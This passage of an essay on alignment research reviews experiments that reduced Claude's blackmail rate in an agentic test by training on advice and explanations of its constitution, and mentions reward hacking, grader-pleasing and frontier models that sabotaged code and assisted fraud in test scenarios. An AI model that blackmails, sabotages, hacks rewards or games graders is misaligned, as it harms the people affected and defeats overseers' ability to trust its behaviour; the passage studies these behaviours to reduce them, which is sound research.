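Claude decides to resist in both the second and third rows, but the version that also discusses its values had a much larger effect. Most surprisingly, the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled the test, even though they contain only conversation, with no actions and no temptation for Claude itself. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved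 more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

The quality of the reasons mattered too. When preparing the advice, Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reward training.

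In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect. They trained two models on documents about different specifications of the models' values, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models generalised differently. The examples were consistent with more than one motive, as Turner and Byrnes would both expect, and the documents helped determine which one each model learned.

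These results suggest that explanations can make good behaviour transfer to new cases, which is one test of understanding. They are weaker evidence that Claude understands ethics. The explanations were reasons that Claude gave to users, with its private reasoning switched off, and a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choice. Better examples might also have strengthened its habit of playing a conscientious character. Most of the training had Claude imitate good answers instead of rewarding it for them, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used rewards. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. Later in 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents in other experimental scenarios (*Agentic Misalignment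 in Summer 2026*).

Researchers could learn more from two further experiments. They could change one morally important fact in a dilemma, for example by revealing that the person had consented, and see whether the model's advice and actions both change. They could also give Claude the fictional documents about its grader before and after the training in reasons. If the model kept its promise whatever it believed the grader preferred, that would be evidence that it wasn't just trying to please the grader, which an ordinary test score can't show.
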